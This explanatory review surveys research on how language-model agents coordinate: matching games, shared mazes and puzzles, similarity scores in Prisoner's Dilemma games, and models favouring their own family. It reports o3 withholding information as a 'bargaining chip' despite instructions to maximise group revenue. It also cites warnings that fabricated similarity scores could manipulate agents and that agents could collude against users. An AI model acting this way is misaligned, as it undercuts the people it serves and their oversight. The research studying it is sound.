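Ballestero and colleagues distinguish two sources of agreement. Baseline similarity is how often two models agree when they have no reason to, as in the first condition. Strategic similarity is what they add or remove when agreement matters. (The paper calls these primary and strategic algorithmic monoculture.)

When models named a number with no reward, 7 and 42 made up 70% of the answers and 1 made up about 6%. With a reward for matching, 1 made up 79%. The models had switched to a number that a stranger would be likely to choose, and someone who knew only their usual answers wouldn't have predicted the switch.

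Strategic reasoning can also produce competing conventions. When models were rewarded for naming the same letter of the alphabet, 50% of their answers were E, the most common letter in English, and 46% were A, the first letter. Both choices are reasonable, but two models that settle on different letters will never match.

When models were rewarded for giving different answers, they often wrote that they should pick something obscure. But similar models tend to think of the same obscure things. When they were asked to name a disease that the other model wouldn't, 5% of all answers were kuru, a rare brain disease.

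The models would have done better by picking at random. If two players choose randomly from n options, they differ with probability (n − 1)/n, which is 92% for the months of the year and 99% for a list of 100 cities. To check whether the models could do this, the researchers had each one write a list of up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies of a model then agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the original test. So the models could produce enough valid answers to vary their choices more than they did.

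Raising the temperature also made the models' outputs more varied, which helped them differ but made them worse at matching. Even at the highest setting, the models did worse than people at differing and better at matching.

Telling models that they faced a copy changed their agreement by only about two percentage points. Kundu and colleagues instead gave models a numerical similarity score before they played.

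### Using baseline agreement as a forecast

Pairs of models that agreed more often with no reward also tended to agree more often in the other two conditions, where the aim was either to match or to differ. Greater baseline similarity therefore went with more success at matching and less success at differing. Ballestero and colleagues plot both relationships with fitted lines but give no correlation coefficients, so it's hard to say how accurately baseline similarity predicts success. The plots also include models paired with copies of themselves, which usually agree often in every condition and could account for some of the trend.

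Baseline agreement can fail to predict how well copies of a model coordinate. With no reward, copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 89% of the time and copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92% of the time. When rewarded for differing, Claude's copies succeeded in about three-quarters of cases, with agreement falling to 26%, while Gemma's nearly always failed, with agreement at 93%. Predicting this difference would require knowing how each model responds to incentives, which the baseline doesn't measure.

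The baseline depends on the prompt. The prompts for the two conditions with rewards included an instruction to think thoroughly before answering, but the original prompt for the first condition didn't. When the researchers added this instruction and reran the first condition with 14 of the models, agreement between copies of the same model fell from 57% to 45%, and agreement across all pairs of models fell from 35% to 26%. Against this new baseline, the reward for matching has a larger effect than it first seemed to, and the reward for differing has a smaller one.

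The models in this experiment answered separately, without exchanging messages or seeing each other's answers, and the researchers calculated how often each pair would have matched. Predicting the result of a game like this doesn't require a similarity score, because researchers can calculate each pair's rate of agreement from how often each model gives each answer under the actual rules. Sixteen sets of answers are enough for all 120 pairs of different models.

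In this case, behaviour measured beforehand predicts the outcome almost perfectly, apart from sampling error. This is because the models are measured in the same situation as the one being predicted, and neither can react to the other. The second condition does not hold in Potter and colleagues' public goods game, where players change their contributions after reading each other's reasoning.

### The game determines the sign

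Suppose two assistants, A and B, each choose one of two machines for the night without communicating, and each picks machine 1 on 90% of nights. They will choose the same machine on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of nights. They therefore succeed 82% of the time if their jobs need to share data on one machine, but only 18% of the time if each job needs a whole machine. If B instead picks machine 2 on 90% of nights, the success rates swap to 18% for jobs that share a machine and 82% for jobs that need separate ones.

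The distance between the assistants is the same in both situations, and only the rules differ. Fitting a forecast to more pairs wouldn't help if every pair had played the same kind of game.

This may explain why similarity helped in all four of Potter and colleagues' games. In each of the three number games, the pair does best when both players make the same choice: both contribute everything, both demand 50 cents, or both pick 0. Word guessing rewards players for having the same associations. None of these games requires the players to do different things. In the creative tasks, where the aim was variety, similarity was a disadvantage.

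A small change to divide-a-dollar could test this. Suppose one player's job costs 70 cents and the other's costs 30, and neither job can be done for less. An equal split would be useless to the first player. Two similar models that both insisted on 50 cents would waste the money, while a demanding model and a modest one might do well if the demanding one had the larger job. Potter and colleagues warn that the relationship could disappear or reverse in other settings, and they cite research in which diversity helped cooperation.

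A realistic task can contain both kinds of game. Two budget assistants benefit from having the same idea of which jobs are urgent, because they can then agree on what to run first. But if both also tend to submit their largest job at midnight, they could use up the budget before either checks what the other is doing. A single similarity score would combine the helpful agreement with the harmful agreement. It would be more useful to list the assistants' decisions, work out whether they need to match or differ on each, and measure their agreement on each separately.

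Similarity could help even when the assistants need to act differently, if they can message each other. One could propose taking machine 1 and leaving machine 2 to its partner, and similar models might be more likely to interpret the proposal in the same way. To test this, researchers could have the same pairs play a matching game and a differing game, each with and without messages, and compare the slope for similarity in all four cases.

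## Do joint failures come from the match between models or from each model's own ability?

Suppose assistants A and B fail to share a budget in 60% of their runs. They may be badly matched, but A might also fail 60% of the time with every partner. Or each might fail that often even with a copy of itself, because neither explains its needs well. A divergence score is needed only if the failures come from a bad match.

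To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test models alone, with copies of themselves and with several different partners.

### Two halves of a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, did this with 32 models, all now old. The task was to find a route through a maze of six squares by six, drawn in text symbols. Each of two agents got a copy of the maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed everything. The agents could talk however they liked for up to 50 turns, but they had to agree on every move. Their score was

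score = (a − b)/a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left to the goal from their last valid position. If the shortest route is eight steps and they stop two steps short, they score 0.75.

Each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. The half-map condition measures how much of the difficulty comes from combining two maps rather than from working with a partner. About a third of the models did significantly worse with half-maps than with the full map. Nearly all did worse working with a copy of themselves than working alone.

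Differences between models can't explain this drop, because the two agents were the same model. A model can misunderstand its own copy if it sometimes puts rows first and sometimes columns. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as (row, column) without stating the order, and the second read them as (column, row). The mistake wasn't obvious at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order.

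Scores also depended on which model spoke first. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, they scored 0.77 on average if o3 sent the first message and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. When paired with a copy of itself, o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, fixing the starting position and asking for the missing squares. When GPT-4.1 mini started, o3 partly adopted its looser style and planned only the next steps. A symmetric similarity score can't account for this difference, because it is the same whichever model starts.

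Davidson and colleagues had o3 send only the first message in a conversation with a weak model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weak model. This substantially improved the results of both weak models they tested, although o3 had seen only half the maze and couldn't have supplied the solution. Bringing o3 in later was less effective, especially after the weak models had talked for a while.

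Some evidence also suggests that the match matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. If only their separate abilities mattered, we'd expect the mixed pair to score between the two same-model pairs. Flash-Lite also gained nothing from being paired with the stronger GPT-4.1, but did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from its own model family.

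Pairs of the same model also disagreed less than mixed pairs, with an odds ratio of 0.60. If half of the mixed conversations contained a disagreement, about 38% of the same-model ones would. But disagreement can be useful. Grok 3 mini did nearly as well with other models as with a copy of itself, and Davidson and colleagues note that it challenged its partners' wrong moves.

### The collaboration tax

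Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended this design to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models from seven providers. Some puzzles were spatial, such as finding a path. Others asked about relations between items, or required an assignment that satisfied a set of constraints. One agent with all the information could usually solve them. The tax is

tax = (score alone with all the information) − (score of two copies with half each)

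A model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 with its copy loses 0.3, or a third of its solo score. For two different models, the loss is the stronger one's solo score minus their joint score.

All 11 models lost the largest share of their solo score on spatial puzzles and the smallest on constraint puzzles. More capable models lost a steadily smaller share, and the weakest lost about half. This suggests that joint failures depend heavily on the models' own ability, but that this ability includes more than solving puzzles, since the models could mostly solve them alone.

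Sun and colleagues identified four stages at which conversations go wrong. In the budget case, an agent might first invent a deadline that neither agent was given. It might then fail to ask its partner about the jobs it can't see. The pair might choose a plan without combining their job lists, and finally the agent that receives the plan might accept it without checking the total. Most failed conversations had at least two of these faults.

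None of these faults requires the agents to be different, and prompting reduced them. Adding four instructions, one for each stage, recovered 38% of the tax on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24 to 52%. Without the instruction to rework the answer before accepting it, the prompt recovered only about 10%. A prediction based on measurements from before the prompt change would therefore overestimate the tax after it, even though the models were the same.

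### Predicting the loss from the conversation

Sun and colleagues also used a regression to try to predict the loss from features of the conversation, such as its length, how often the agents agreed or disagreed, and how much of its own information each agent revealed. The regression explained 47.5% of the variation in the share of the solo score that models lost when tested on kinds of puzzle not used to fit it. It explained 41% when they fitted it to same-model pairs and applied it to mixed pairs.

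These are good results for held-out tests, but the conversation features don't explain all of the regression's accuracy. The regression also included labels for the model and the type of puzzle, and its largest positive coefficients were for the weakest models, so some of its accuracy reflects which models generally do badly. For a model held out completely, the regression still ranked the cases well but couldn't predict the size of the loss. Someone with a newly released model could use it to guess which puzzles would cause the largest losses, but not how large those losses would be.

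A bigger limitation for choosing a partner is that conversation features don't exist until the interaction has begun. They could still provide an early warning. For example, software could alert a person if neither of two budget assistants had asked about the other's jobs in their first few messages. Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that early messages matter a lot, but Sun and colleagues' features describe whole conversations, so it's unclear how well the first few messages would predict failure.

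The evidence on mixed pairs is limited. Sun and colleagues tested only three, each combining the weak GPT-4.1 nano with a much stronger model. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35.

| Stronger model | With its own copy | With GPT-4.1 nano, stronger model first | With GPT-4.1 nano, nano first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

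All the mixed pairs scored closer to the stronger model's result than to GPT-4.1 nano's. The pair from the same developer, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano, did about as well as the other two, but a single pair can't show that a shared developer makes no difference. Which model went first mattered little, and starting with the stronger one didn't always help. The pair with o3 did better when o3 started, but the pair with GPT-5 did slightly better when the weaker model started.

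### Separating the partner from the match

With only a few mixed pairs, we can't tell whether a pair does well because the two models suit each other or because one of them is a good partner in general. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) tested all 25 pairings of five models in the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. One player, the defuser, can see a bomb but has no instructions. The other, the expert, has the manual but can't see the bomb. They have to talk to solve the bomb's puzzles.

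No model defused a bomb with several puzzles in real time when playing with a copy of itself, while the ten human pairs defused an average of 2.8 out of ten. The researchers therefore used single-puzzle bombs for the 25 pairings and stopped the clock while the models wrote. Each pairing attempted 110 bombs, ten of each of 11 puzzle types. The table shows the percentage each pairing defused.

| Defuser | Expert: Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | InternVL 3.5 | Qwen3.5 |
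|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 32.7 | 20.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.3 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.4 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 10.9 |

Success ranged from 6.4% to 40.9%. As defuser, Sonnet did as well with Gemini as with a copy of itself, but worse with the other three. GPT-5.2 and Gemini defused 33.6% of bombs when GPT-5.2 was the defuser, but only 13.6% when Gemini was. As with speaking order, a symmetric similarity score would be the same in both cases.

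To see how much depends on the match, we can split the results as in the speed-dating study and predict each pairing from its members' averages alone:

predicted success = defuser's average + expert's average − overall average

Gemini averages 20.5% as defuser, Sonnet averages 28.0% as expert, and the overall average is 20.9%. From these averages, Gemini with Sonnet would be expected to reach about 27.7%, but the pair reached 37.3%. With GPT-5.2 as the expert, Gemini would be expected to reach 20.4% but reached only 13.6%.

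Across the whole table, this formula explains about 83% of the variation between pairings. If every attempt were independent, luck would account for about 7 of the remaining 17 percentage points. That would leave roughly 10 points for the match between the two models, although an estimate from five models is very uncertain.

Even this 10% may not come from compatibility. InternVL defused few bombs with any expert, and 28% of its attempts to touch a puzzle part failed because it named a marker that wasn't there. A good expert can't help much when the defuser keeps making this mistake, so the expert's skill matters more when the defuser is competent. A formula that only adds the two players' averages leaves this out, and the resulting error looks like an effect of the match between them. Multiplying the players' skills might predict the results better, without any measure of how different they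 are.

Same-model pairs succeeded more often than predicted, by 3.5 percentage points on average. This fits Potter and colleagues' finding that similarity helps, but there are only five such pairs, and the formula underestimates success for the two weakest.

### Tests of one model can miss faults in teamwork

Even if most of the variation comes from each model's own ability, testing a model without a partner may not show how well it will play with one. Parekh and colleagues asked models separate questions on skills the game requires, such as finding the right instructions in the manual or counting objects in an image. Gemini had the best average score on the questions for both roles but was a mediocre defuser. InternVL scored 36% on the expert's questions and Qwen 56%, yet InternVL was slightly more successful as an expert. The models also behaved differently with different partners. Sonnet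 sent messages in 22.5% of game steps when playing with a copy of itself, but in 34% when it was the defuser for another model.

A team's finished work can contain hidden faults. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta et al., 2026) describes a team preparing to deploy software. One agent passes along the verified version, another specifies a different version, and a third produces a complete plan that omits the verified one. The plan would pass a check for completeness alone.

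Mazumder and colleagues planted problems like this in 900 tasks. In some, they gave one agent a code and measured how far it travelled through the team. In others, they gave one agent a false fact and counted how many later responses relied on it. The code travelled 94% of the way on average in teams of Qwen-3.5-35B, compared with 80% in teams of GPT-4.1 mini. But 21% of the Qwen teams' responses relied on the false fact, compared with 18% for GPT-4.1 mini, a trade-off that a single accuracy score would not show.

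The way agents were connected explained 7–40% of the variation in how far the code travelled, depending on the model. Information was most likely to disappear where one agent had to merge messages from several others. Such merging points are part of how the agents are connected, not a property of one model or a mismatch between two. Mazumder and colleagues used their scores to identify faults but didn't test whether the scores predict success on tasks.

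### Skill and willingness

The collaboration tax falls as models become more capable, but capable models can still cooperate badly. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model each held different information and needed information from others to complete their tasks. A public list showed who had what. Sending information was free, the sender kept what it sent, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. However, an agent's earnings counted only the tasks it completed itself.

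Software that always asked, shared and submitted promptly completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Differences between partners can't explain this large gap, because every group consisted of copies of the same model. Across eight models, all now old, the correlation between performance and general capability was 0.16. Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8.

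Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, an agent mainly had to decide whether to share, which tests willingness. When software answered every request, the agent had to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks, which tests skill. The table gives results as percentages of the optimum, and the last column multiplies willingness by skill.

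| Model | Normal game | Willingness | Skill | Willingness × skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 22 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 4 |

For six of the eight models, the product is within 10 percentage points of the normal result. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly, but for different reasons. Flash shared information well but struggled to complete tasks, while o3 could complete tasks but shared poorly. In its private reasoning, o3 described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". When agents received a bonus for sharing, worth 10% of a task, o3's output nearly tripled.

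Capability predicts success in the puzzles but not in this game, possibly because the two reward sharing differently. In the puzzles, both agents get the same score and each needs the other's information, so neither gains by holding back. Results therefore depend mostly on skill, which tends to rise with capability. In Yadav and colleagues' game, sharing doesn't increase the sender's own earnings, so results depend more on willingness to share, which doesn't necessarily rise with capability. This would also explain how o3 could be a good partner in the maze and a very poor one in this game. Two budget assistants with separate users are in a situation closer to this game than to the puzzles.

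Automating one side amounts to testing a model with a scripted partner. Researchers could run this test before pairing two models, but the score may not apply to a real partner. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, yet its output fell from 50% to 17% of the optimum when software made the requests. If automation had only removed its need to ask, its results should not have got worse. Its willingness to share may depend on how many requests it gets or who sends them.

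### Forecasting when extra agents help

It is also possible to predict whether a team is worth using without considering differences between models. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent is good enough at the task. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45%.

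The researchers fitted a regression to 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark to predict performance. In held-out tests it explained 37.3% of the variation and picked the best team structure 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a method that used only the model's capability. But a simpler regression using capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so adding coordination measures, single-agent performance and interactions between these factors gained only 1.3 percentage points. None of the predictors measured how different the agents were. The held-out cases also came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so the results are weak evidence of how well the regression would predict performance on new kinds of task.

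In a separate check, Kim, Gu and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of cases. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that this was 15 of 16 cases, with 20 tasks each. Arithmetic partly explains why a threshold exists, because a single agent that succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from teammates but lose up to 90.

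Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple model of how discussion could produce a threshold. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability u and a right agent becomes wrong with probability v. If p is the share of agents that are right, then

change in p = (1 − p)u − pv

Let p be the agents' accuracy before a round, u the probability that an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one, and v the probability that an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one. Accuracy falls if p is above u/(u + v). With u = 0.3 and v = 0.2, the threshold is 60%, so agents that start at 40% accuracy rise to 50% after one round, while agents that start at 80% fall to 70%.

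In this model, the threshold depends on how persuasive right and wrong answers are, so it need not be 45% everywhere. The match between models could also matter. If a partner convinces an agent only when the partner is right, v is zero and discussion can't reduce accuracy, however good the agent is.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also shows that discussion can appear to help a team when the gain comes only from making more attempts. In one set of results, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a simple vote among five agents that never communicated was right 74.7% of the time.

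Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service. Their team of agents had one that talked to the customer, one that used the company's database and one that advised on policy. In the two cases where the rule predicted a team would help, the team did 13 and 22 percentage points worse than a single agent. The result may be specific to this team, because the agent that made the plans couldn't see the exact specifications of the database tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written.

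In another case, with single-agent success near 45%, the team and the single agent tied. When Yang and Shi used a different model to play the customer, the team scored 10 points higher than the single agent. Anyone forecasting the result from the agents' own success rate alone would have to specify which model played the customer.

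## What happens when models are told how similar they are?

Potter and colleagues' models never saw their own similarity scores. But agents that can read a published compatibility score before they act may behave differently because of it. Suppose a public directory lists two budget assistants as a good match. If each assistant then pads its request because it expects the other to tolerate the padding, publishing the score will have made the prediction wrong. A low score could cause the failure it predicted if each assistant expects trouble and claims budget early.

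### Why similarity could be a reason to cooperate

Suppose each assistant can either request only what it needs (cooperate) or pad its request (defect). The table gives the points for each combination, with yours first. These payoffs make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in any Prisoner's Dilemma, you do better by defecting whatever your partner does, here by one point.

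If you know that your partner will make the same choice as you, perhaps because you are copies of one program, you can't end up with 3 or 0. You will both get 2 if you cooperate and 1 if you don't. This argument for cooperating comes from evidential decision theory, which treats your own choice as evidence about what your partner will do.

Causal decision theorists reject the argument. They count only what your choice causes, and nothing in the game lets it influence your partner's choice. Your partner will either cooperate or defect, and in both cases you do better by defecting. If your partner is a copy of you, it will presumably see this too, and you will both defect. The objection is serious, and philosophers have argued about it for decades, mostly through a related puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

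*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the dispute by considering the people who design the agents. Each designer submits a policy, and before acting, each agent receives a number measuring how much the two policies differ. If one designer makes a policy greedier, the number changes and the other agent acts differently. This effect is causal, so even a causal decision theorist has to take it into account.

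In their simplest example, each designer picks a threshold, and the agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no higher than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one designer lowers a threshold to 0.9, that agent cooperates 80% of the time and its partner cooperates 90% of the time. In the game above, your partner's cooperation is worth 2 points to you and your own defection is worth 1, so the first agent averages 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0 points, the same as before. If a partner's cooperation is worth 3 points instead, lowering the threshold reduces the agent's average from 3 to 2.9.

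Telling models how similar they are can lead to cooperation only if the similarity score contains real information about their policies. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a signal that never varies adds no new equilibria (situations where neither player gains by changing strategy alone). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. Even an informative signal doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

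In their experiments with a more complex version of the game, neural networks that learned by repeatedly adapting to each other also generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random policies, 26 of 28 runs settled on partial cooperation. The average score was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection.

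### Nine models and a stated percentage

Kundu and colleagues tested what language models do when the similarity signal is only a sentence in the prompt. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, meaning how similarly the two reason about the same strategic problem. They also told it that the other agent could see this too and that each was trying to maximise its own points. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and the researchers made up the values in this experiment.

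Six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at a stated similarity of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60 and 80%. GPT-4o mixed the two moves at every level and became only slightly more cooperative as the percentage rose.

GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity score. At 100%, it accepted that both players reasoned the same way and concluded that both would defect, much as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, doing so in 70% of runs, and fell back to 0% cooperation at higher scores. In one run at 80%, it calculated that cooperating would earn more on average. In one at 100%, it argued that an identical reasoner would also recognise defection as the better move. With ten runs per score, the exact peak is uncertain, but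 a higher score did not always lead this model to cooperate more.

Two copies of GPT 5.4 mini get 1 point each, even though they are as similar as two models can be. If Gemma reads that it is 80% similar to GPT 5.4 mini, it will cooperate and get nothing, while GPT gets 3. Predicting these outcomes requires knowing how each model responds to the similarity score it reads, whether or not that score is accurate. Researchers can measure this response one model at a time.

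The prompt's wording also affects cooperation. When Kundu and colleagues replaced "80% similar" with "20% different", and reworded the other scores the same way, Claude defected at every level. Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent even when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available.

A low similarity score can reduce cooperation that would have happened without it. In the game Stag Hunt, two players get 5 points each if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. Hunting a hare always earns 3. Without a score, the models usually hunted the stag, but Claude did so less often when it was given a score below 80%. Publishing an accurate score of 60% could therefore make a pair that includes Claude less likely to hunt the stag together.

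### The threshold of one half

Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium to explain the behaviour of the models that responded to the score. Suppose both players follow the same strategy and you consider switching to another. You assume that your partner will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is an equilibrium if no switch would raise your average payoff. This is the usual equilibrium condition when b is 0, because your partner never switches with you, while a b of 1 means your partner copies every switch you make.

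In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if both players cooperate, you get 2. If you switch to defecting, your partner joins you with probability b, leaving you with 1, and otherwise keeps cooperating, giving you 3. The switch earns

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

on average. This is no better than 2 if b is at least ½. If both players defect, you get 1, and switching to cooperation earns

b × 2 + (1 − b) × 0 = 2b

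which is better than 1 if b is above ½. Above one half, mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium, and below one half it is mutual defection.

The threshold changes with the payoffs. If the payoff is 5 for mutual cooperation and 6 for exploiting a cooperator, the threshold falls to one fifth. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma did become more cooperative in games like this, cooperating nearly all the time once the stated similarity reached 10 to 30%. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the threshold, and it made little difference to the models' behaviour. With more reasoning, Gemini also switched more sharply at around 50%. The definition therefore describes some models quite well, though not GPT 5.4 mini, which behaves as if b were always 0.

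But a percentage can mean different things. Some models took 80% to mean that their partner would make the same choice as them 80% of the time and the opposite choice the other 20%. Cooperating then earns 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, and defecting earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.4. Claude calculated these figures in the run at 80%. On this reading, cooperating earns more than defecting only above 75%. Two models given the same score of 60% could therefore interpret it differently and make opposite choices, even if both calculate correctly.

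### Where the score comes from

A real similarity score has to come from some measurement. Kundu and colleagues repeated the test with five of the models and named the benchmark that had supposedly produced the score. They used seven existing benchmarks, including moral dilemmas, questions about decision theory, and a survey of everyday interests that asks, for example, how much you would like to drive a bus. In the prompt, they urged the models to think hard about how important the benchmark was to their decision.

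The models responded to a given percentage score in roughly the same way whichever benchmark they read about, although with a few benchmarks they cooperated at slightly lower scores. Claude's behaviour changed more than the other models' did, but it changed for every benchmark. Claude now cooperated more as the score rose, and its cooperation no longer fell at the highest scores.

The researchers also included similarity scores based on coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process had generated for each agent. These scores don't help predict how a partner will act, but Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the scores as noise, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of runs, respectively, when the score was 100%. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite research in which people were more helpful to strangers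 who shared their birthday.

Cooperation based on a meaningless similarity score isn't stable. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that when the score is uninformative, neither player has a reason to do anything but defect. An agent that ignores the score will therefore take advantage of agents that cooperate because of it.

Next, Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores from 150 questions on each of four benchmarks. They counted how often two models gave the same answer. They also had each model read its partner's answers, reasoning or both, and rate how similar they were to its own thinking without seeing its own answers. Nearly all the scores were between 62 and 99%, except for answer agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which models often disagreed. The models still rated themselves as highly similar on this test after reading each other's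 reasoning.

The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with these scores. The table gives the average points per player.

| Benchmark | Answers agree | Models rate answers and reasoning | Models rate answers only | Models rate reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |
| Decision theory questions | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
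| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |

In this game, the average payoff is 1 plus the share of cooperative moves. The same five models therefore cooperated about 2% of the time when their scores were based on agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, and about 73% of the time when the scores were based on agreement on moral choices. The benchmark matters mainly because it strongly affects how high the score is, since models respond to a given score in nearly the same way whichever benchmark it comes from.

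Part of that difference comes from the format of the questions. Two models answering at random would agree on about half of the moral choices, which have two options each, but on almost none of the exam questions, many of which need a written answer. Agreement of 60% would therefore be only slightly above chance on the moral questions but far above it on the exam. The prompts that named a benchmark included these chance levels, but the models made little use of them.

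The average payoff also doesn't show which models benefit. If GPT 5.4 mini always defects and the other four models always cooperate, the average is exactly 1.80, the highest figure in the table. If each model also plays a copy of itself, GPT, which ignores the score, averages 2.6 points and each of the others 1.6.

### A score as evidence and as a target

A similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if it is evidence of what the partner will do in the current situation. The score in Oesterheld and colleagues' game meets this condition because it depends on the policies that will make the decision. An agreement rate on exam questions isn't tied to the decision in this way, so a budget assistant that cooperates because of one is taking a risk.

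Telling models how similar they are also gives others something to exploit. A developer could publish whichever benchmark makes its model look most like popular ones, or train the model to match their answers on that benchmark without changing how it negotiates. An agent could simply claim in a message to be 95% similar. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could be used to manipulate agents in real use, and that accurate scores could help similar agents collude against users or third parties.

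Showing models their similarity score can therefore make it less valid, even if it predicted outcomes well when they couldn't see it. To test this, researchers could have the same pairs of models play with their true score, with no score and with a score taken from another pair. If the other pair's score changes their behaviour as much as the true one does, the change comes from seeing the number rather than from how similar the models actually are.

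### The partner's name as a signal

Agents often don't need a similarity score, because they can see which model their partner is. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied whether models treat partners differently depending on which model the partner is. They define welfare regard as a tendency to care about what is good or bad for another agent for its own sake, and not because the agent is useful. Whether AI models have any welfare is disputed, and the researchers measured only behaviour that looks like regard, without establishing its motive.

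Researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven settings. In one, the model managed another agent that was receiving abusive code reviews, and the researchers recorded whether the model offered comfort. In others, the model could give up some of its own resources. Opus showed regard for the other agent 38% of the time on average, and the other models did so 27 to 32% of the time.

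Opus showed regard for Claude models 48% of the time and for other companies' models 36% of the time. Gemini also favoured its own family, mainly by comforting or helping other Gemini agents, while Grok treated other Grok agents worse than other companies' models. Averaged across settings, each model's rates for its own family and for others differed by at most 13 percentage points.

Three of the settings resemble the budget problem. In each, Opus had just enough of a resource for its own work, and its partner could do nothing without a share. The partner's tasks also needed much less of the resource, so Opus could help it a lot by giving up a little.

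| What Opus could give up | To another Opus | To the other four models |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs on a shared computing cluster (share of its jobs) | 22.5% | 17.7% |
| Capacity for running software tests (share of runs in which it gave any) | 75% | 26% |
| Money for office supplies (share of runs in which it funded its partner's list) | 45% | 21% |

The difference for software tests is very unlikely to be chance, but the evidence in the other two rows is weaker. Models in general also don't favour copies of themselves. Across all five models, pairs of the same model gave test capacity in 83% of runs and mixed pairs in 80%, a difference that could easily be chance. For some models, the setting mattered much more than whether the partner was a copy. GPT-5.5 gave away test capacity in 95% of runs but money in only 3%, although the trade-off was similar.

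Another Opus might receive more because it asks more persuasively. To check this, Cassel and colleagues changed the name that Opus saw for its partner in the office-supplies setting. The table shows how often Opus gave its partner money, with 80 runs in each case.

| Partner's actual model | Name shown: Opus 4.8 | Name shown: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

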